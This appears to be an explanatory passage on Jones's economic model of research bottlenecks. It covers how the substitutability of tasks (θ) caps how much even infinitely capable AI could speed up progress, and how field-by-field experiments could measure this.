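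M is a legitimate variable in a causal equation because it is exact for that equation, as a superlative index is exact for certain preferences, but it is exact only for that equation. A field with weaker bottlenecks needs a different average, so an AI system with the same abilities could be ahead in one field and behind in another. Jones notes that benchmarks usually report the arithmetic average, which suits an exam but not the design of a rocket, where one mistake can ruin the project.

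The model also gives infinite intelligence a definite effect. If machines account for a share *s* of research spending and become infinitely productive at their present tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s)^((1 − θ)/θ)

With *s* at one-third and θ at −1, this is (2/3)⁻², or 2.25. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges does the rest, the factor is 1.44. Taking over human tasks makes a much larger difference. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress could be 4 times as fast, and with 90% it could be 225 times as fast.

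These ceilings depend heavily on θ. Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another corresponds to a θ of about −0.64, which would raise the ceiling of 2.25 to 2.8. A θ of −0.1 would raise it to 86. Davidson and Houlden combine AI labour and computing power for experiments in a way that corresponds to a θ of zero, where there is no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore about θ and how many tasks will stay with people.

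Jones's main evidence is an earlier study, with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, of teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the typical θ was about −1. But that study compared teams of people, and a mix of people and machines may behave differently. Jones also points out that computers now do in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is suggestive evidence about economics but weaker evidence about pure mathematics or software design, where Jones accepts that thinking makes up nearly all the work and very capable AI could speed up progress enormously.

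Jones proposes settling the matter field by field with experiments. Researchers would vary the quality of the work on one task, such as coding, and measure how much the whole project speeds up. If much better coding speeds up the project only slightly, the field has strong bottlenecks, and a capability index that rises mainly because of coding will overstate how much faster research in that field can go.
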